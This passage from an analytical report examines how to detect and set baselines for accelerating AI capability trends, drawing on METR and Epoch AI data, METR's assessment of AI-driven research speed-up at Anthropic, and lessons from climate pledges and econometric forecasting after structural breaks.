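The two-part model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's tasks are a poor test of that flattening, since METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The ECI is a better test. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 17 points a year. It had not risen again by mid-August, but two months without a new record is unremarkable, since Claude 3 Opus barely improved on GPT-4 after nearly a year.

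The two-part model had not clearly failed by then, but nothing in the data favoured it over continued growth. Its argument about breakthroughs is still a good reason to include a scenario in which no new source of rapid gains follows reasoning.

### How soon could anyone have known?

If the acceleration began in April 2024, analysts had very little data to detect it with at first. In the current ECI data, only five models set records between then and the end of the year, and only two of them, o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models. The index did not exist until 2025.

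With today's scores, o1-mini would not have stood out in September 2024, because its score of 136.6 was below 137.7, the top of the 90% range around the trend line for models without reasoning training. o1 was the first clear outlier, scoring 142.7 in December against an upper limit of 139.2. Detection was harder at the time than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI fitted the line partly to models released later. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's first report, in March 2025, noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but this was speculative because it relied on only six data points.

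An automatic alarm for accelerations would not have helped much. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. An analyst who initially thought an acceleration 20% likely should therefore think it only about 40% likely after an alarm, even if the method never missed a real one. On the historical data, the method estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, just under the researchers' threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm.

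Telling a steeper slope from a one-off jump took longer still. An analyst who thought o1 was a one-off jump, and expected scores to rise from there at the old rate of about 6 points a year, would have predicted 144.8 for o3 in April 2025. It scored 147.1, which was 2.3 points above the prediction and within the usual scatter of about 3 points. GPT-5 was 3.2 points above the prediction in August, and Gemini 3 Pro was 4.5 above it in November. Analysts could therefore be reasonably confident in a new slope only in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration used data up to that December.

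By then, 20 months had passed since the estimated break. The difference between 8.3 and 15.5 points a year adds up to about 12 points over that time, or more than two doublings of the time horizon. An analyst who waited for this evidence before revising the baseline would have had one that was too low by a factor of about five.

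## October 2025 to December 2026: a further acceleration and the dispute over its cause

On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon at about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the record for the end of the year. If the trend since 2019 continued, the record would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th was about 40.

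Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate alone could hardly justify such a large revision. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the bottom of that range Opus 4.6 would have been barely better than Opus 4.5. Cotra also looked at individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, although these were unusually well-specified jobs.

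The January forecast was too low mainly because it assumed growth close to the old rate. A 4-month doubling time, closer to the pace since 2024, would have given 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile. Starting from 12 hours in February, the same doubling time gives about 68 hours by December, while reaching 100 hours would require doubling every 3.3 months. The revised forecast therefore assumed only slightly faster growth than the recent trend.

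METR's tasks could not show which forecast was better. In May, METR reported an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers its measurements unreliable above that point. This lower bound is consistent with both of Cotra's medians. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the model's scores on other benchmarks to suggest a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite took only about 30 hours.

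The hours one person would need may also be a poor unit for such long tasks. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month-long software project into parts, so a model that can do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by sharing them among copies of itself. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring how long a team would take instead. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons measured in solo hours could start growing faster than exponentially without any acceleration in AI research.

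### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for an acceleration from inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

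The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

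METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said other factors had probably influenced the acceleration's start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of model training.

Most of the evidence for the 80% figure is not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the benchmark trend themselves but have to trust METR's judgement about its cause.

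Few forecasters had expected this much acceleration so soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The early-2026 forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that AI would double the pace of companies' research around early 2028, once time horizons reached six months.

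Whether the factor is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

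In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

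A threshold of this kind depends on a baseline rate. If the AECI now rises by 29 points a year, progress has sped up 1.9 times from an earlier rate of 15 points a year, but only 1.45 times from a rate of 20. Anthropic could therefore meet or miss its threshold depending on which earlier period it treats as normal, even if everyone agreed on the current rate.

### Tasks that need judgement

Benchmark scores can rise faster without an equal rise in useful ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. The new tests included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026),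 which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

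This weakness does not contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, because researchers could still choose the experiments while AI agents write the code, run it and find the faults. But the weakness limits how much AI could speed up research, because choosing the right experiments would eventually become the bottleneck.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and got 26.7 hours for the best model in September. On the companies' own work, the horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of that gap arises because the 26.7-hour estimate is for the best model from any company. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

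Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and the data do not cover Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon directly to forecast what AI will do at work.

Two reanalyses of METR's older tasks make it less likely that the acceleration after October 2025 came from flaws in the time horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's assumed relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by spring 2025, so the flat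 part of the curve made progress before then look too fast and can't have produced a later acceleration.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

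### AI as the cause

The case for AI as the cause depends on how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Cotra's estimate amounts to these two equations:

$$g = (1-s) + s\,m, \qquad m = u^{a}$$

Here *g* is the rate of capability progress relative to the old rate, and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. The rest came from growth in training compute. Methods improve *m* times as fast when researchers work *u* times as fast. The exponent *a* is below 1 because researchers also need compute for experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it.

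Cotra treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, which makes *a* one half. If methods supplied half of earlier progress, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve three times as fast, which requires researchers to work nine times as fast. If methods supplied two-thirds, researchers need to work about six times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

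Such self-reports may be much too high. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from Mythos at 4x, while Greenblatt thought it was about 1.6x. If the staff are still overestimating by the same ratio, the figure of 12 falls to 4.8, and Cotra's equations give overall progress of 1.6 to 1.8 times the old rate, which would still be a large acceleration.

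The value of *a* is just as uncertain. In April Anthropic estimated that AI would have to speed up its staff by a factor of about 40, ten times the reported factor of 4, to double overall progress. On that estimate, even a genuine speed-up of 12 would not double progress. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the April estimate was right or whether Anthropic has since changed it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds growth in the computing used for experiments, with exponents from a model by Greenblatt:

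$$m = u^{0.55}\,k^{0.45}$$

In this version, *k* is the computing researchers have for experiments, as a multiple of what they would have had on the old trend. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more computing. If *k* rises as much as *u*, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying this to METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments can use more computing even if the final training runs grow at the usual rate.

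How much of the acceleration to attribute to AI depends on whether Anthropic would have expanded its experiments without it. If the company expanded them only because AI agents made more of them possible, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too. Either way, a regulatory limit on computing for experiments could slow progress.

### A one-time jump at Mythos

Another explanation is that Anthropic trained a much bigger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times as large. On Anthropic's index, Mythos seemed to bring six months of progress in two. A company can't enlarge its models that much every few months, so if this explanation is right, progress should return to its earlier rate. Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI.

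Early estimates of the acceleration depended heavily on where analysts placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth in Anthropic's data up to Mythos rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, released about two months before Mythos, raised the factor to 4.28, because a single high score then determined nearly the whole slope.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no lasting change in speed. The scores of unreleased models are evidence against this, because they stayed on the steeper line. Including more unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

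A smaller jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. When the faster growth started ten weeks after Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, the multiple was 1.69. The error bars are too wide to choose between these fits and METR's single change of slope, so some of the factor of 1.9 could come from a gain that Anthropic can't repeat.

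### One trend break per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI, rather than to AI researchers or an unusually large model. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in the same way then, but it underwent a similar change in late 2025.

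nostalgebraist sees only one speedup per company in the public data, with the frontier following whichever company was ahead. If reasoning had doubled the speed of the whole industry and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist does not see an increase of that size.

Epoch AI's public index supports this. Its record score rose only about a tenth faster between November 2025 and June 2026 than between April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates the trend broke, and the end of 2025. METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with this, since OpenAI's fast progress raises the earlier rate in the comparison. METR suggests two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

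There is also some evidence that the two companies improved their models in different ways. SemiAnalysis's *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came only from post-training the same base model, while Anthropic gained a lot from larger pre-training runs.

The timing is less convincing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with extended reasoning, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend break. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore works only if Anthropic didn't greatly scale up its reasoning training until later that year. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would confirm it.

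Reasoning training and AI assistance could also have contributed one after the other. METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI now sustains most of it. This implies that Anthropic's progress would have slowed by now without AI's help. The public data show only that the faster pace continued, which nostalgebraist would also expect.

### What would separate the explanations

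The explanations make different predictions about the next models and about records that the companies already hold.

| Main cause | Anthropic's next models | OpenAI and Google | Revealing internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Fast growth continues and may steepen | A further acceleration as their agents improve | How much slower research is without the newest models |
| More computing for experiments | Growth follows the supply of computing | The same | Computing used for experiments, month by month |
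| One unusually large model | Growth returns to the old slope | Jumps after unusually large training runs | Training compute for Mythos and the models around it |
| Reasoning training arrived late | Fast growth continues in a straight line | No second acceleration from this cause | Computing used for reinforcement learning in 2025 |

A second acceleration at OpenAI would be strong evidence against the idea that each company speeds up only once. A straight trend line at Anthropic would be less informative, because the line would also be straight if AI assistance grew just fast enough to make up for easy ideas running out.

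Experiments could measure AI's contribution more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Random assignment avoids relying on people's own estimates of how much AI has helped them. But this pilot compared one AI model with another, so it measures only the benefit of upgrading, not the full benefit of using AI. It also used only one engineering task with a clear measure of success, and people may gain much less when they have to decide what to investigate. To estimate *u* for a whole company, METR would need similar results across many kinds of research work.

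Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. The first and last measures bear directly on the dispute. But to compare the causes, analysts would also need the same figures from before October 2025, as well as staff numbers, because some of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted credited hiring.

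### Private models and changes of leader

Most analysts have to draw baselines from released models, and the dates on their charts are release dates. If a company's best internal model has a score of *a* + *bt* and the company releases each model after a delay *δ*, the public score is

$$y = a + b\,(t-\delta)$$

A constant release delay lowers the public trend line without changing its slope. At 29 points a year, a three-month delay puts the public score about 7 points behind. If the delay grows, the public trend also understates the rate of progress. For example, if a company waits one month to release a model at the start of a year and four months at the end, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, which is enough to hide a speed-up of a third. A company that starts releasing its models sooner will seem to accelerate even if its research continues at the same pace.

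The gap between internal and public models can be small. dprkay notes that two internal models on METR's chart differ from public models of the same date by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. But outsiders can't tell from the public models when the gap is small, and a baseline for a pledge about training has to describe unreleased models.

Changes of leader cause a different problem. The industry's frontier at any moment is the score of the best company:

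$$F(t) = \max_i\,(a_i + b_i\,t)$$

Suppose company A starts at 130 and gains 12 points a year, while company B starts at 122 and gains 20. B takes the lead after one year, so the frontier rises by 12 points a year until then and 20 afterwards. The maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so changes of leader will look like accelerations even when no company accelerates.

This also changes what a pledge by the leader achieves. If B stops after 18 months, at 152 points, A catches up four months later and continues, taking the frontier to 160 a year after B stops. The industry's trend would have taken it to 172, so the pledge holds the frontier back by 12 points. An analyst who assumed that progress would stop with B would estimate the effect at 20 points.

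## Earlier cases: climate and economic baselines broken by events

Climate negotiators have dealt with broken baselines since the 1990s, long enough to show which fixes lasted. Economists have studied why forecasts fail after a break and what forecasters can do about it.

### Kyoto's spare permits

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country received one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it was allowed to emit, and could sell the permits it didn't need. Russia and Ukraine had to keep their emissions at or below the 1990 level. Much of Soviet heavy industry had collapsed since then, so both could do this without any climate policy and still have spare permits, which critics called "hot air".

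Ukraine used only 43% of its 2008–2012 emission permits, which covered 4.6 billion tonnes in total, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012* (2016). The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2013) put the combined surplus of all countries' permits at over 13 billion tonnes, including 5.8 billion held by Russia, 2.6 billion by Ukraine and 0.8 billion by Poland.

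Most of the collapse had already happened when the negotiators met. Climate Action Network's campaign newsletter *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble* notes that Poland promised to cut emissions 6% below their 1988 level when they were already about 20% below it. Poland could have increased its emissions by 17% and still kept its promise. Another of the network's newsletters, *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010), attributes the generous limits to a miscalculation of future emissions. The limits also had a diplomatic use, since the protocol could not take effect without Russia after the United States withdrew.

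An emissions limit that requires no cuts is harmless by itself, but trading made it harmful because a buyer could emit an extra tonne for each permit while the seller cut nothing. The sellers earned income from the permits, which gave buyers a cheap way to comply.

The protocol also let countries carry unused permits into the next period. If countries used all 13 billion, they would have to do essentially nothing until 2026, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto’s Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*. At the 2012 Doha conference, negotiators put the old permits into separate accounts and tightly limited their use, and the main potential buyers said they would not buy them. Negotiators also compared each country's new allotment for 2013–2020 with eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. A country whose allotment was larger lost the difference. This rule replaced a reference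 year from before the collapse with recent measurements. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* reports that Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan strongly opposed the rule because it stopped them from building up a new surplus by choosing a weak target.

The new rule was sound but came too late to have much effect. Russia accepted no emissions limit for the second period, and the Doha amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

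### The EU's surplus and an automatic repair

In the EU emissions trading system, power plants and factories must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. The EU had set the supply of allowances years in advance, so it did not change when the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output and therefore emissions. Companies could sell any free allowances they didn't need or save them for later. By 2015 an allowance cost well under €10 (Budín, 2026, *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*), so companies had little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

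The EU's repair, the Market Stability Reserve, does not depend on a better economic forecast. Each year, officials add up the allowances that have entered the market since 2008 and subtract those that have left it, as Carbon Market Watch (2026) explains. The result, *T*, determines how many allowances, *R*, the reserve withholds from auctions over the following 12 months. In millions:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.24\,T & T > 1096 \\ T - 833 & 833 \le T \le 1096 \\ 0 & 400 \le T < 833 \\ -100 & T < 400 \end{cases}$$

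A negative number means the reserve releases allowances. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives *T* for 2025 as 1,023 million. That is 190 million above 833 million, so the reserve withholds that many allowances from September 2026. A year earlier, *T* was about 1,148 million and the 24% rule withheld about 275 million. The two formulas give the same answer at 1,096 million, so supply does not change suddenly when *T* crosses that level.

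The rule works the same way whether a surplus comes from a recession, a pandemic or cheap solar panels. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* reports that the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion allowances through the reserve by the end of 2024. That is nearly three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. The price of an allowance passed €100 in February 2023, although stricter EU targets and the energy crisis also pushed it up.

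The repair was slow, with the reserve starting only 11 years after the crisis. People also disagree about which allowances count as surplus. *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), by the climate think tank Sandbag, puts the surplus at 1,902 million allowances because it includes those in the reserve and others set aside for new companies.

The rule can also change. It currently cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, but in April 2026 the European Commission proposed keeping them as a buffer, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes* (2026). The Lucas critique therefore applies here too, because companies have to guess the future rule when deciding whether to save allowances.

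### Two decades of low solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes a World Energy Outlook each year. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar installations declined to about 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the world was on course to install nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025, which is more than six times the scenario's figure for 2035.

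Solar installations kept growing while the IEA kept projecting that their growth would stop, so this error did not come from a sudden event. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised the starting point each year to match the latest data, then drew a roughly flat line from it. According to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), a review of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that their projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but even their most optimistic scenarios had far too little solar.

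pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) describes the usual defence, that the scenarios are not forecasts. A scenario based on existing policies is indeed a baseline, and it should be too low if governments later add subsidies. But panels were also getting cheaper every year, and a baseline ought to include that.

A low baseline makes solar policies look more ambitious than they are. If a government had promised in 2018 to install twice as much solar as the IEA projected, it could have called the target ambitious even though the market was about to deliver more. Companies planning gas or coal plants could also cite the IEA's projection as evidence that solar wouldn't take their customers.

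The IEA changed its scenarios in 2019 and then raised its forecasts several times. Its May 2021 forecast of that year's renewable installations was nearly 40% higher than its forecast from a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021). In the 2025 outlook, solar installations average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The forecast is again nearly flat from the latest figure, though it could be right this time. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its forecast of renewable growth to 2030 by 5%, partly because of policy changes in China and the United States.

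### Mexico's revised baseline

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge, and some measure theirs against their own projection of business as usual. The emissions such a pledge allows are

$$E = (1-r)\,B$$

where *B* is the projected level and *r* is the promised cut. The government chooses both numbers, but headlines usually report only *r*.

Mexico promised in 2015 to cut its 2030 emissions to 22% below a projected 973 million tonnes, or 36% below with international support. The 22% cut allowed 759 million tonnes. An early version of the document gave the projection as 787 million, according to WRI's *Mexico Becomes First Developing Country to Release New Climate Plan (INDC)* (2015). In December 2020, the Government of Mexico's *Nationally Determined Contributions* (2020) kept both percentages but raised the projection to 991 million. This raised the emissions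 allowed under the 22% cut by 14 million tonnes, to 773 million. The projection assumed no climate policy, and anything Mexico had done since 2013 counted as a reduction.

Greenpeace sued in March 2021 over the 14 million tonnes, as the UN treaty portal InforMEA records. A court revoked the new pledge that October and reinstated the old one. In November 2022 Mexico replaced it with a pledge of larger cuts, 30% from its own resources and 40% with support, again from a raised baseline. Climate Action Tracker's *Mexico*, an assessment by a group of climate researchers, estimates that the 30% cut would allow emissions of 803 to 874 million tonnes outside forestry. The original pledge had allowed 757 million. Part of the difference arises because the new baseline assumes forests will absorb 158 million tonnes, whereas the original target assumed 14 million.

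Mexico dropped the projection in November 2025 and pledged to emit 364 to 404 million tonnes in 2035, or less with support. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, in *Achieving a High Ambition Pathway with Enhanced Subnational Climate Action in Mexico* (2026), calculates that that range is 35% to 41% below the 2023 level. By the same calculation, the 2030 pledge allowed anything from a 4.3% fall to a 3.6% rise.

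A government can't loosen an emissions limit set in tonnes by revising a projection. However, Mexico's limit still applies to emissions minus whatever its forests absorb, and Climate Action Tracker estimates the unconditional cut outside forestry at only 16% to 31%. A fixed limit also fails to constrain emissions if the economy shrinks enough, as happened under Kyoto.

### Shifts in the mean

A forecasting model can leave out a lot and still do reasonably well. If a model of wages omits several influences that fluctuate around a stable average, its forecasts will be less precise, but they will be too high about as often as too low. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that serious forecast failure comes mainly from shifts in the average. When the average moves, the model keeps predicting a return to the old one, so its forecasts all miss in the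 same direction.

In charts of such forecasts, each new forecast starts at the latest data and heads back towards the old average. The software seller Timberlake calls these charts hedgehog graphs, and gives British productivity and eurozone inflation as examples. For something that grows steadily, the relevant mean is the average growth rate. That mean shifted for the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, when its growth sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

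A simple remedy is to add the model's latest error to its next forecast:

$$\dot y_{T+1} = \hat y_{T+1} + e_T, \qquad e_T = \delta + \nu_T$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's forecast, *ẏ* the corrected one and *e* the latest error. That error consists of the lasting shift, *δ*, and random noise, *ν*. The correction removes the shift but carries the old noise into the new forecast, which doubles the variance of the error one step ahead and more than doubles it further ahead.

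Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested this on British wages. They fitted a model to data from before 1980 and forecast the period up to early 1993, after Margaret Thatcher's government had changed economic policy. The table shows their results for forecasts of the wage level two years ahead. The last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the first two.

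| Correction | Average error | Spread of errors | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% too high | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Latest error | 2.5% too high | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Average of latest four errors | 3.0% too high | 4.9% | 5.7% |

Adding the latest error removed most of the bias but made the forecasts slightly less accurate overall, because it also added that quarter's noise. Adding the average of four errors instead kept most of the reduction in bias and added much less noise.

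This kind of correction works for a jump in level. If the slope has changed, the corrected forecast starts out accurate and then diverges from the actual values again. The IEA in effect corrected its solar projections this way every year, and the projections failed because their slope was wrong too.

Mistaking one kind of break for another can be worse than ignoring the break. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the pandemic lockdowns. The first simply related each month to the one before. It fitted the data badly but forecast the next 18 months far better than the second, which fitted well because it included seven adjustments for sudden changes. Castle and colleagues suggest that the adjustments accounted for the lockdowns only as changes in level,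 when the way each month depended on the last had also changed. Their forecasts improved when the model allowed for both kinds of change. Analysts of AI face a similar choice when they decide whether reasoning models brought a one-time jump or a new rate of progress.

### How much old data to keep

After a break, it seems natural to discard everything that came before. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this is often a mistake. Old data bias the estimate towards the old trend, but they also reduce the noise. For a simple average of growth rates, the expected squared error in the estimate is

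$$\left(\frac{v_1}{v_1+v_2}\right)^{2}\Delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{v_1+v_2}$$

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the numbers of observations from before and after the break, *Δ* is the change in the growth rate and *σ* is the size of the noise. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the noise that remains after averaging.

Suppose a capability index used to gain 2 points a quarter and now gains 4, with random variation of 3 points from quarter to quarter. An analyst estimates the current rate by averaging the gains from the most recent quarters. The table gives the typical error in that estimate, in points per quarter.

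| Quarters averaged | Bias, 2 quarters after the break | Noise | Typical error, 2 quarters after | Typical error, 8 quarters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Mean of the four estimates | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Half a year after the break, the two-quarter window is the only one without bias, but it gives the worst estimate. Even a four-year window, with nearly all its data from before the break, does slightly better. After two years, there are enough post-break observations to use alone. The best window also depends on the size of the break. If growth had risen to 8 points a quarter instead of 4, averaging four quarters soon after the break would give a typical error of 3.4, and the two-quarter window would be best.

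Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that a forecaster should keep more old data when the break is small or recent, or when the new data are noisier than the old. In practice, nobody knows the exact date or size of a break, so they also suggest averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths, either equally or with more weight on those that have recently done well. In the example, the equal average beats the forecast from any one window soon after the break and comes close to the best one later.

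These methods shorten the time a baseline stays wrong after a break, but they don't predict the break. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no further break happens during the forecast period, and a correction based on past errors can't start until there has been an error.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Everyone in these climate disputes measured emissions in tonnes, whereas AI capability has no agreed scale. The tonne is partly a convention, because adding methane to carbon dioxide requires a conversion factor. When Climate Action Tracker adopted newer factors in 2025, its estimates of the emissions allowed under Mexico's 2030 pledges rose. But the factors are published, so anyone can convert the old figures into new ones. For AI, converting a time horizon into index points depends on a rough statistical relationship that may change.

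Climate and economic forecasters also have better data than AI forecasters. EU companies report verified emissions every year, while leading AI developers often withhold even their training compute. Clements and Hendry could judge each correction on more than 40 forecasts. Epoch AI's test for an acceleration used 17 record-setting models, and its analysts had to use the same 17 to look for the break and estimate the new slope.

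Kyoto's worst problem, the sale of surplus emission allowances by countries with loose targets, may not carry over to AI. No market exists for unused allowances under AI limits, so a pledge too loose to constrain anyone would usually have no effect. It could still do harm if another government made a real concession in exchange, such as lifting export controls.

Delay does more harm in AI. If time horizons double every four months, a rule that relied on year-old measurements would use time horizons an eighth of their current length. The EU could let surplus allowances build up for a decade and then cancel billions of them before anyone used them, but a developer can't take back model weights it has released.

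## Five ways to set an AI baseline that can survive a break

In an invented country, developers have 100 units of AI computing. The government expects the total to double every year, reaching 800 in three years, and pledges to cap it at 600. If the forecast is right, the pledge prevents 200 units, a quarter of what the country would otherwise have had.

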